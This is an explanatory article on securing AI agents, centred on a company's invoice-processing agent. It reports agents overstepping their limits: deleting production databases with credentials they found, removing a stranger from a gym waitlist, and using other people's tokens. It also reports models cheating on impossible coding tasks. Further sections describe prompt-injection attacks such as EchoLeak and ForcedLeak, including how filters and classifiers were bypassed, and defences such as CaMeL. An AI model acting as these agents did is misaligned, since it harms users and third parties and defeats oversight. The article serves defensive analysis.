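Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the system's provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

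The same minimum applies to the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

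These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the three articles unchanged.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

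A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company shouldn't rely on this exemption for an agent whose model, tools and instructions change every few months.

The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses, and entering supplier bills isn't among them. If the company asked the same agent to rank job applicants, the answer would change. Accounting and tax law require the company to keep its invoices and ledger, usually for years, whatever software it uses.

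Many systems keep their logs for less than six months by default. Microsoft's Entra, for example, shows 30 days of activity to customers with a premium licence. A company that needs a longer record has to export the logs before they disappear.

### The privacy cost of storing mail

Logging the full text of every email the agent reads would help an investigator, but it would also copy personal data into the log. Even an invoice mailbox contains names, private phone numbers, the bank details of self-employed suppliers and occasionally a message about somebody's illness. An agent with access to Ines's own mailbox will read much more. Anyone who can search the log could then read mail they could never have opened, and a thief could find it all in one place.

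The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't override data protection law. The 2026 amendment confirms that EU rules on personal data and the confidentiality of communications continue to apply. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A company still needs a reason to include personal data in the log and a reason to keep it for longer than six months.

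Storing the records separately from the mail text lets an organization keep the records for years. The text sits in an encrypted store that only a few investigators can open and that deletes each message after, say, six months. The hash chain stays valid after a deletion because it contains only a hash of each message. If the text were part of the chained record, erasing one person's data would break the chain.

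A plain hash isn't always enough to hide personal data. Someone can try to identify the bank account behind a hash by hashing many likely account numbers and looking for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers. These also depend on a secret key, so nobody without the key can test guesses. Screenshots from browser agents are harder to protect, because an auditor needs the picture itself. They also take up hundreds of megabytes or more per thousand steps.

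If the company deletes the text and discovers after a year that a supplier's account number was false, it can tell from the record which email the agent had read, but nobody can read that email or run the job again. The company can reduce this loss by keeping messages that led to unusual actions, such as the one request a day to change bank details, for longer than the rest. Shah and Kathrotia add that the source of a memory note should remain available for as long as the agent keeps the note, which is a good reason to give the invoice agent's notes an expiry date.

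## Instructions hidden in mail and documents

An agent can do serious harm without exceeding its permissions. For example, an invoice agent might be allowed to read a shared mailbox and request changes to suppliers' bank details. If text in a fraudster's invoice leads the model to request a new account number, the agent makes one permitted read and one permitted write. The mail service and the database allow these actions because they check the agent's identity against its rights and have no information about what prompted the request.

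### The confused deputy

Programmers ran into this problem decades before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the files there.

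SYSX also contained the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote the statistics on Tymshare's authority and the debugging output on the customer's, but it had no way to tell the operating system which it was using. The obvious fixes didn't work, because banning output to SYSX would have blocked customers with a legitimate reason to write there, and banning output to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then let programs choose between their two authorities for each request, but some applications soon needed more than two.

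He preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer who had no capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler.

A language model is easier to confuse than the compiler was, because it receives the company's instructions and the supplier's letter as one text, whereas the compiler received the file name separately from its own code. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which the model uses the user's authority to follow text that has none of its own. An inbox is a difficult case because access rules protect it, but strangers can put text in it.

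Agents need some of the instructions they read, such as a tool's documentation on how to call it, so removing every instruction isn't an option. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, useful instructions differ from harmful ones in where they came from and how far they change the task. Web browsers have a similar problem with scripts that pages load from elsewhere, but a browser can identify which site supplied each script, while an agent usually has no reliable record of who wrote the sentence it is acting on.

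### An invoice that asks for a new bank account

Suppose a PDF invoice arrives with a correct amount and a genuine order number. It also contains text a person wouldn't notice, saying that the supplier has changed banks and telling the agent to update the account. If the model follows this instruction, each of the invoice agent's limits has a different effect.

| Limit | Does it stop the fraud? |
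|---|---|
| The standing instruction never to change bank details | Often, but nothing guarantees it |
| SSO, short-lived access tokens, a vault for secrets | No, because the agent signs in properly and nobody has stolen anything |
| Read-only access to one mailbox | No, because reading this invoice is the agent's job |
| A script that fills in the portal form | It keeps the agent away from the portal's settings page |
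| Database permissions | They stop the agent from changing the account, but let it request the change |
| The check against the purchase order | No, because the supplier and the amount are correct |
| Rate limits and spending caps | No, because one such request a day is normal |
| The approval gate | Yes, if the approver phones the supplier on a number already on file |
| A 24-hour delay on payments | Only if somebody notices within a day |
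| The audit trail | No, but it shows afterwards which email the agent had read |

(The one request a day is illustrative, like the agent's other figures.) Nearly all the protection comes from the database permissions and the approval gate. If the company had let the agent write to supplier records, the same invoice would have redirected every later payment to that supplier, and the company might not have noticed until the real supplier sent a reminder a month later.

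The approval gate can miss hidden instructions because the harness shows the approver the original scan, in which the hidden text is invisible. The request may then look as if the agent had a good reason for it. The harness should also display the text that the model received and mark any passage that doesn't appear on the visible page. A fraudster can also write a plausible covering letter about a new bank without hiding any text, which is how criminals deceived clerks long before agents existed. Only the phone call protects against that, and a tired approver may skip it.

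The injected text could also have a delayed effect through the agent's memory. The agent can save notes without approval, so the text might lead it to record that the supplier "confirmed its new account by phone". When an openly worded request arrives three weeks later, the agent cites its own note in support. The company can prevent this by never accepting a note as confirmation and by showing the approver which email each note came from.

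Stealing information is harder in this design but still possible. The agent can't send mail, but it supplies five values to the portal, where suppliers can read them. The invoice number is free text, so a hijacked agent could put another supplier's price in that field. The script that fills in the form can reject any invoice number that doesn't appear in the document the agent is processing. This check takes a few lines of code and prevents most such leaks.

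### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. Copilot's access was legitimate, because it works within the permissions of the employee who asks.

An attacker only had to send that employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. Text in the email then led the model to put confidential details from those documents in the web address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, without a click, which sent the details to the attacker's server. Anything Copilot had retrieved for the question was at risk, and that could include mail, files and chat messages.

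Microsoft's defences included a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed links to outside sites, and a rule limiting where images could come from. Aim's researchers got past all of them by wording the email as if it were addressed to a human reader, writing the link in a form the filter missed, and sending the request through a Microsoft service that was on the list of permitted addresses. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

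Noma Security described a similar flaw, ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce in September 2025. An outsider planted instructions through a public contact form, and an employee later asked the agent to deal with the enquiry. The agent could read the company's customer records and load images from domains on a trusted list. The registration of one of those domains had lapsed, and the researchers bought the domain for about five dollars. Salesforce recovered it and began to let its agents send data only to addresses on a trusted list.

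Both were demonstrations by researchers, so they prove that the theft was possible but not that criminals were doing it. In each case the agent read only what it was allowed to read, and the data left through a side effect that nobody had thought of as a way to send data. Christodorescu and colleagues found the same pattern in other attacks. Of the 11 they analyse on real agent products, most violated secure information flow, the principle that governs where data from a given source may go. Fewer violated least privilege, so tighter permissions alone would have left many of these attacks possible.

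### How often attacks succeed

The best-known early test is AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. Progent's developers reported an attack success rate of 1 percent on it, and rates that low are no longer unusual. But AgentDojo's attacks are public and don't change, so a low rate is weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got through most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

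AI developers have since moved to harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two of the company's older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. It instead reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests. The benchmark is based on a contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models without the user noticing, and that some of the attacks on each model succeeded.

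Gray Swan then selected about 1,800 attacks that had worked on several models and now runs them against newer models. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

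The figures for the Claude and Gemini models come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, and the other two from OpenAI's. The comparison is only approximate because the two companies report on slightly different sets of attacks, and because OpenAI's figure for Astra includes its safeguards, while Anthropic switched off its protections against injection. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24 and 53 percent.

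The kind of work matters as much as the model. Fable 5.1's overall rate was 1.0 percent, but it was 4.1 percent for tasks where the agent clicks on a screen, 0.3 percent for coding and 0.0 percent for tasks where it calls tools. This is another reason to give the invoice agent a narrow tool for the supplier portal instead of a browser.

These tests still use fixed attacks, which Anthropic warns can give a false sense of security. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which trains it on the test scenarios. For the coding tests, Shade also practises on older Claude models before attacking the new one. The browser test uses attacks that had worked against an older model. The results below are for Fable 5.1.

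| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Clicking on a screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards in the first three rows are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browsing test adds a second model that can block dangerous tool calls. Anthropic calls the coding tests deliberately permissive, since a real attacker seldom knows the target so well and 200 attempts would probably attract attention. That reasoning is fair, but an invoice mailbox accepts mail from anyone, and most companies never examine failed attempts.

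The two coding rows differ only in the attacker, and the success rate rises sixfold. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding test had failed. Seven months later, Shade's stronger version succeeded in 91 percent of its attempts on Opus 5, a newer model. The tests weren't identical, but a score of zero evidently depends on the attacker.

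Fable 5.1's own record in the stronger test is better than it looks in the table. When a request looks like hacking, Anthropic's classifiers pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They passed on about 64 percent of the requests in the test. Every successful attack was among these, and not among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company that picks a model for its resistance to injection should therefore ask the vendor which other models may answer in its place.

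Newer or larger models aren't always safer. In the stronger coding test, 19 percent of attacks on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded without safeguards, a far lower rate than for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its injection tests, which is encouraging, but a company has to check the figures for the model it runs.

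None of Anthropic's adaptive tests covers an agent that reads mail and calls a few narrow tools, which is what the invoice agent does. The nearest figure is the 0.0 percent for fixed attacks on tool-calling tasks. If the company prudently assumed Fable 5.1's overall rate of 0.1 percent for a single attempt, and a fraudster sent one hostile invoice every working day, the chance of at least one success in a 250-day year would be

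1 − 0.999<sup>250</sup> ≈ 22%.

This assumes the attempts are independent, which probably overstates the risk, because a model that resists an attack once is likely to resist similar ones. But as Anthropic points out, a fraudster can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a 0.1 percent success rate, that would hijack about one agent on average and cost the sender almost nothing.

A model that resists an attack can still cause trouble if it doesn't report it. In tests by the security company Reco, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly the same safety scores, but Opus 4.8 usually explained what was wrong with the text, while 61 percent of Fable 5's responses were empty. If the invoice agent's harness treats an empty response as a finished job, a supplier's bill goes unpaid and nobody learns of the attack. The harness should send any invoice that gets an empty response to a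 clerk.

### Keeping the dangerous combination apart

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that even a model that refuses 99 percent of hostile instructions is a poor basis for security, because an attacker can search for an instruction that works and use it every time. They doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a probabilistic component. The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and to design the system so that this does little harm.

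The simplest such arrangement comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who in 2025 named three properties that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out

An agent that has access to private data, reads content from outsiders, and has a way to send information out can leak the data to whoever wrote the content. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the leak. All three were present in EchoLeak, where the way out was an image loader, although it hardly looked like a way to send information.

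Willison's rule addresses leaks. An attacker can also trick an agent into entering a fraudulent bank account, which requires only that the agent read untrusted content and be able to change a record. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, also from 2025, covers this case by widening the third property, external communication, to include any change to the state of a system. Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of the three properties in one session.

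The invoice agent reads strangers' mail and the company's past invoices, and it proposes ledger entries, so on a strict reading it has all three. Its approval gate satisfies the rule only for large invoices and bank details. The 108 small entries a day (an illustrative figure) go through without a person's approval. For those, the company relies on the purchase-order check and the daily cap, which limit the damage from a hijacked agent but do not prevent the hijack.

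### Separating the reader from the actor

The company could instead split the invoice agent in two, with one model that reads the incoming mail but has no tools or memory, and another part that can act but never receives the mail. Willison proposed a version of this, called "dual LLM", in 2023.

For an invoice, the process would look like this:

1. The harness gives the reading model the email and its attachment, and nothing else.
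2. The reading model must answer in a fixed form with the supplier, invoice number, date, amount and order number, plus a yes or no for whether the message mentions bank details.
3. Ordinary code checks each value. The amount must be a number, the supplier must be in the directory, and the order must be open.
4. The acting part receives the checked values and proposes the ledger entry.
5. If the answer about bank details is yes, the harness sends the original message to a clerk.

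A hidden instruction can still hijack the reading model, but the model can then only give a few false answers. It has no field for an account number, so it can't request a new one. If it falsely reports that a message doesn't mention bank details, the old account stays in place, which is the safe outcome.

The protection comes mainly from the fixed form. If the reading model could return a free-text summary, a hostile instruction could travel inside it and reach the acting model. Once the values are checked, the acting model has little left to do, and for routine invoices a short script could replace it. The company loses flexibility, because a clerk has to deal with any message that doesn't fit the form, such as a supplier's note that one bill covers two orders.

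An extra model call for each invoice would add 120 a day, which is a small cost beside the agent's 1,200 tool calls. (Both figures are illustrative.)

### Tracking where each value came from

A fixed form suits one repetitive job. For more varied work, researchers have tried letting the agent handle outside text while ordinary code tracks where every value came from. A policy check can then use that origin, which was missing when the database accepted the fraudster's request. Surapani and colleagues describe the decision as combining a record of who delegated which authority to whom with a record of where each piece of information came from.

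Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented the best-known design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy.

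Suppose the company had a separate agent that prepared payments. An employee asks it to pay the bill in message 7731, and the first model writes something like this:

```python
mail = read_mail(7731)
amount = extract(mail, "amount due")
supplier = find_supplier(mail.sender)
prepare_payment(supplier.account, amount)
```

The first model has not read the message, so the message can't add a line to the program. If *O*(*v*) is the set of sources of a value *v*, and the program computes *v* from *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>*, then

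*O*(*v*) = *O*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *O*(*x<sub>n</sub>*).

The company's policy could require that the destination of a payment come only from its supplier records:

*O*(account) ⊆ {supplier records}.

If the program had instead extracted the account number from the message, the number's label would include the sender, and the interpreter would block the payment however convincing the message was. This resembles Hardy's capabilities because the authority to name a destination is attached to the data rather than to the program that uses it.

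The lookup in the third line requires a judgement from the designer. The program finds the supplier by the sender's address, so under the strict rule the account also depends on the message, and the policy would block every payment. The designer can instead treat the lookup's result as coming from the supplier records alone. The message can then influence which known supplier receives the money, but it can't introduce an account that isn't already in the records. That trade-off is acceptable for most companies, provided the lookup checks the sender's address properly.

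Labels also don't guarantee that a value is true. The agent has to take the amount from the message, and a false amount will pass unless something compares it with the order. If an employee asks the agent only for a summary of the message, hostile text can distort the summary without triggering a tool call, and CaMeL doesn't protect against that.

In AgentDojo, an agent with CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. It used two and a half to three times as much model text for a typical task. The guarantee covers only what the policies express, so it depends on how well they are written. But a cleverer email doesn't weaken it, which is an important advantage over a defense measured only by its success rate against attacks.

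Researchers at Microsoft published a related design, FIDES, in the same year. It labels data by how trustworthy its source is and who may see it. When a tool returns untrusted text, the harness stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a separate model a narrow question about it, such as whether the message contains an invoice. It can therefore adjust its plan as it works, which is harder in CaMeL, where the program is written first.

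Work on screens is harder, because the agent has to look at untrusted pages to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the model write a plan with many branches before it sees any page. The resulting agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models, a much larger loss than in AgentDojo.

### Whether office work can do without the combination

Many of the tasks companies want agents to do seem to require what these defences forbid. An assistant that answers customers has to read their messages, look up their accounts and write back. BNY's agent for client enquiries does this, as does any agent that schedules meetings or chases late payments. One objection is therefore that an agent barred from combining these three steps is safe but of little use to companies. The benchmark results partly support this objection. CaMeL's 77 percent comes from AgentDojo,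 where few tasks require a new plan, and Progent did much worse on the replanning tasks that Li and colleagues built.

Part of the objection goes away once the company looks at each run instead of the whole agent. A supplier who asks when the company will pay invoice 2291 needs information only about that invoice. If the harness loads only that supplier's records for the run and takes the reply address from the supplier directory, the agent still has private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, but it can leak only what that supplier is allowed to see. FIDES can express this as a rule that a message may go to a recipient only if that recipient may see everything that went into it. The harness must clear the model's context before it handles the next supplier, or the first supplier's prices may end up in the reply to the second.

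A person can also take over the step that sends information outside the company. The invoice agent drafts its replies, and a clerk reads each one before sending it. The clerk is more likely to catch an obvious leak, such as another supplier's price list, than a subtle one, and the reading takes up working time that the agent was supposed to save.

Some work fits neither approach. An executive's assistant that reads all her mail, searches all her files and writes to anyone on her behalf can't be confined to one correspondent, and approving each message would defeat its purpose. The company then depends on the model to refuse hidden instructions and on the vendor's safeguards to catch what the model misses. With Fable 5.1, an attack may still succeed once in a thousand attempts or once in eight, depending on the task and on how well the attacker has prepared. A company might accept those odds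 for arranging lunches. It should be much slower to accept them for a mailbox that receives board papers, and it doesn't need to accept them for supplier invoices, where a form with five fields is enough.

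## When an agent uses access nobody meant to give it

Even when nobody is trying to manipulate an agent, it can misuse access. If one step of a job fails, the agent may try to finish another way, using a forgotten password, a colleague's account or a website function that the developers never locked. Nobody listed this access among the agent's permissions, so the company's approval gates and rate limits may not cover it.

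### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it came across credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

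The agent needed a credential for this, so it searched for one and found an API key in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted every other operation, including deletion, and he says Railway gave no warning of this. The agent sent one request, and Railway's server carried it out without requiring confirmation. The whole process took nine seconds. The volume contained production data, and Crane says its backups were stored in the same volume and were deleted too. The newest backup he could still restore was three months old.

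The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, though Crane calls this one a confession. The key and the request, which Railway confirms, are much better evidence.

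### Railway's account

Railway had already recovered the database when it responded in a blog post, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full, and quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard where customers manage their systems. Either way, Crane couldn't restore them himself.

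The post also acknowledges that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, while the same deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway's staff already knew about the difference. In *Postgres volume lost*, posted on 13 April, another customer (antjanlaban, 2026) reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same API call. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Eleven days later the agent at PocketOS made the same call. Railway then extended the 48-hour window to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

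Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway key to certain operations, environments or resources. Railway's Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower kinds of key, including one for a single project that the customer can restrict to one environment. He admits that the page for creating keys didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a key gave it more access than the work required.

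A key restricted to staging should not have worked on a production volume. But Crane wanted to manage web domains, presumably those of the live service, so he would have needed a production key anyway. A key that could only change domains would have protected him. Abdelwahab mentions such fine-grained permissions only for OAuth, which Railway offers to outside applications acting for a user.

At each step, one change would have prevented the damage or limited it.

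| What happened | Change that would have helped |
|---|---|
| The agent responded to a credential error by trying to delete a volume | A harness that stops at such errors and asks a person |
| It found a key in an unrelated file | A workspace with only the files for the task |
| A key meant for domains also permitted deletion | A key limited to changing domains |
| The request reached Railway | A network rule that blocks Railway's API from the agent's workspace |
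| Railway deleted the volume immediately | The 48-hour delay that the dashboard already had |
| The customer's backups became unavailable too | A recent copy with another provider, under a separate login |

Any one of the first five changes would have saved the data. The first is the least dependable, because the harness has to recognise which errors matter. Only Railway could make the fifth, and it at least partly controlled the third. PocketOS could have made the others itself.

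Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools. A fixed set of tools restrains an agent only if it has no other way to reach the service, and the agent at PocketOS found one in a file. Abdelwahab's claim that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

### The gym booking

In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported on a man named Andrew, who had asked his AI assistant to book him into a popular gym class. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Claude as the model. It discovered that the booking system accepted requests the gym didn't allow, so it could book classes much further ahead than the rules permitted without using a stray credential. It also removed the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third.

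The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the server checked whether users were acting for themselves when they made a booking or joined a waiting list, but not when they cancelled. The assistant could therefore remove a stranger from the list but couldn't put them back, because rejoining required the stranger's own account. When Andrew told it to undo the change, it reported that it couldn't.

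The Australian Signals Directorate published a notice about the story the day after it appeared. The directorate classes the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. It advises users to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other people. Such review would have helped here only if the assistant had asked before each request, because the place was already gone when it reported the cancellation.

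This case is awkward for a company because the flaw was in someone else's software. The fictional company can't repair the supplier portal that its invoice agent uses. If the portal doesn't check who is cancelling a bill, an agent with a general browser might cancel another customer's bill, but the fixed script can't, because it only types five values into one form.

### A live database mistaken for a scratch copy

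Deliberately granted access can also have unintended effects. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a case from 28 July in which a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair a personal website's database and gave it access to the live version. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structures. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma needed a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it wiped before each run. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables.

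The title of Antipov's (2026) Russian report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, quotes the agent's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." According to the report, the site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and its users and reviews. Prisma rebuilt the tables from an outdated plan, so two tables missing from that plan disappeared. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other copies, and had to rebuild the rest.

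A narrower key would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS. Here the developer wanted the agent to change the live database, so any list of permissions would have included changing it. Nothing checked that the target was the intended one. Prisma's documentation warned users not to enter the same address in both fields, but the software didn't stop them from doing so.

### Everything the process can reach

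An agent can often do more than anyone deliberately allowed, because a program started by an employee normally inherits that employee's access to the computer. The agent can then use any files, logins and connections available through that access. On a developer's laptop, these can include years of old projects, some with access keys in them.

A folder can also give an agent access to files outside it. In the alleged deletion of 48,000 files in September 2026, the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the loss to a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another. The test copy contained a junction to the real project, so changes inside the copy destroyed the originals.

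An agent can gain access through sessions that are already open, without needing a password, or through other agents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an internal trial that involved both. The model needed to search the company's knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack credential on the computer and used it to ask another bot its question, in a public channel and under its user's name. The user had intentionally given it broad permissions on that computer, though probably not with this in mind.

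A company can estimate an agent's reach before deployment by following the credentials. Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be everything the process can open at the start, and let *K*(*R*) be everything that the credentials lying in *R* would open. Then

*R*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *R<sub>n</sub>* ∪ *K*(*R<sub>n</sub>*),

and the company repeats the step until it adds nothing new. At PocketOS, *R*<sub>0</sub> contained the files on the machine where the agent worked, and a single step added the production database. The formula doesn't cover unprotected functions like the gym's, which nobody can find by looking for credentials.

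Suppose the invoice agent's harness runs on the same server as the posting program, which keeps its database password in a settings file. The agent has no tool for opening files on the server, so it cannot read the password. If a developer adds such a tool for debugging, and another for running database commands, the agent could use the password to write directly to the ledger, even though its documented permissions would still be accurate. The €5,000 approval threshold and the cap on entries would not apply, because the posting program enforces both. Exposure, calculated earlier as €400,000 in two hours under the program's rate limit, would then have no fixed ceiling. (These figures are illustrative.)

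### Closing the unintended routes

The most general remedy is an isolated workspace, usually a container or a virtual machine, which works like a small separate computer for the agent. The harness copies in the files for one job (for the invoice agent, one email and its attachments) and deletes the workspace afterwards. The files must be real copies, because a link would give the agent access to the originals.

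Backups belong outside the agent's workspace for the same reason. In November 2026 Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Cross reports that he recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

Isolation also limits who can contact the agent. Krebs on Security (2026) treats this as a core principle of securing agents, because it reduces the risk of prompt injection.

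Next, the company should remove stored secrets from any place the agent can read. It has to revoke each key it finds as well as delete the file, because copies may survive in backups and in the code's version history. The search should include keys everyone believes are harmless. Crane says he would never have stored the domain key if he had known it could delete volumes. A vault outside the agent's reach can then hold any credentials the agent still needs.

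Production needs its own account with the hosting company and its own credentials. Labels such as "staging" and "production" don't restrict access if a server accepts the same key for both. Abdelwahab notes that an agent may be wrong about which environment it is working in. If the staging credentials don't work in production, the mistake causes only an error message.

The developer with the shadow database wanted changes in production, so separate accounts would not have helped. Instead, the agent can write the change and a different program can apply it, much as the posting program does for the invoice agent. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announces a service that would do this for customers of Prisma's database hosting. It would back up the database and then make the change, so neither the developer nor the agent would have credentials for the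 live database.

Network restrictions make a stolen or forgotten key less useful. The invoice agent's workspace needs connections only to the mail service, the supplier portal, the database and the model's provider, so a firewall can block everything else. A coding agent is harder to confine because it may need its hosting company's API for ordinary work. A firewall can't separate safe Railway requests from dangerous ones by address, because the deletion at PocketOS went to a general address for API requests and only the text of the request specified the operation. A company would need a gateway that reads each request and refuses deletions.

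Rules on the server protect data whichever program sends the request. The gym's software needed a line of code to check that a booking belongs to the person cancelling it. Madden describes a similar safeguard in the new version of Prisma, which has no shadow database. Each database carries a marker recording its current version, and a planned change will not run unless the marker matches the version it expects. He concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the production credentials from connecting directly and bypassing this check.

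The server can also require confirmation before a deletion, but a person has to give it. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name, or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type the name too, so approval by message is better, as long as the agent can't read the message.

### Who is to blame

People who have studied these cases disagree about whether the harm came from the model's behaviour or from access the companies had failed to restrict, which a careless employee could also have misused.

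Crane's account contains good evidence against the model. He was paying for Anthropic's flagship model at the time, and his project's configuration included explicit safety rules, but the agent went ahead without asking. He also cites an earlier case in which Cursor's agent ran more commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and a member of Cursor's team then acknowledged a critical bug. Even so, Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway, and says he will deal with the model's responsibility separately.

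The system card for Opus 4.6 shows that Anthropic had seen similar behaviour before the PocketOS incident. In an internal trial, the model had to submit code to GitHub but wasn't signed in. It found and used another employee's misplaced access token, although Anthropic says the model was aware that the token belonged to somebody else. A monitor that checked about a tenth of the model's actions in internal coding work found other occasional cases, but Anthropic gives no rate for them.

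Instructions helped only partly. When Anthropic gave the model coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, the model cheated in 50 percent of them, and in 23 percent when the prompt told it not to. In tasks on a computer screen, it often worked around obstacles in ways the user hadn't approved, even when its instructions discouraged this.

The problem occurs with more than one developer's models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity describes losing an entire database while the agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to fix an administrator's login. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of harm by agents with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, and nobody can turn its count into a rate without knowing how many agents were running.

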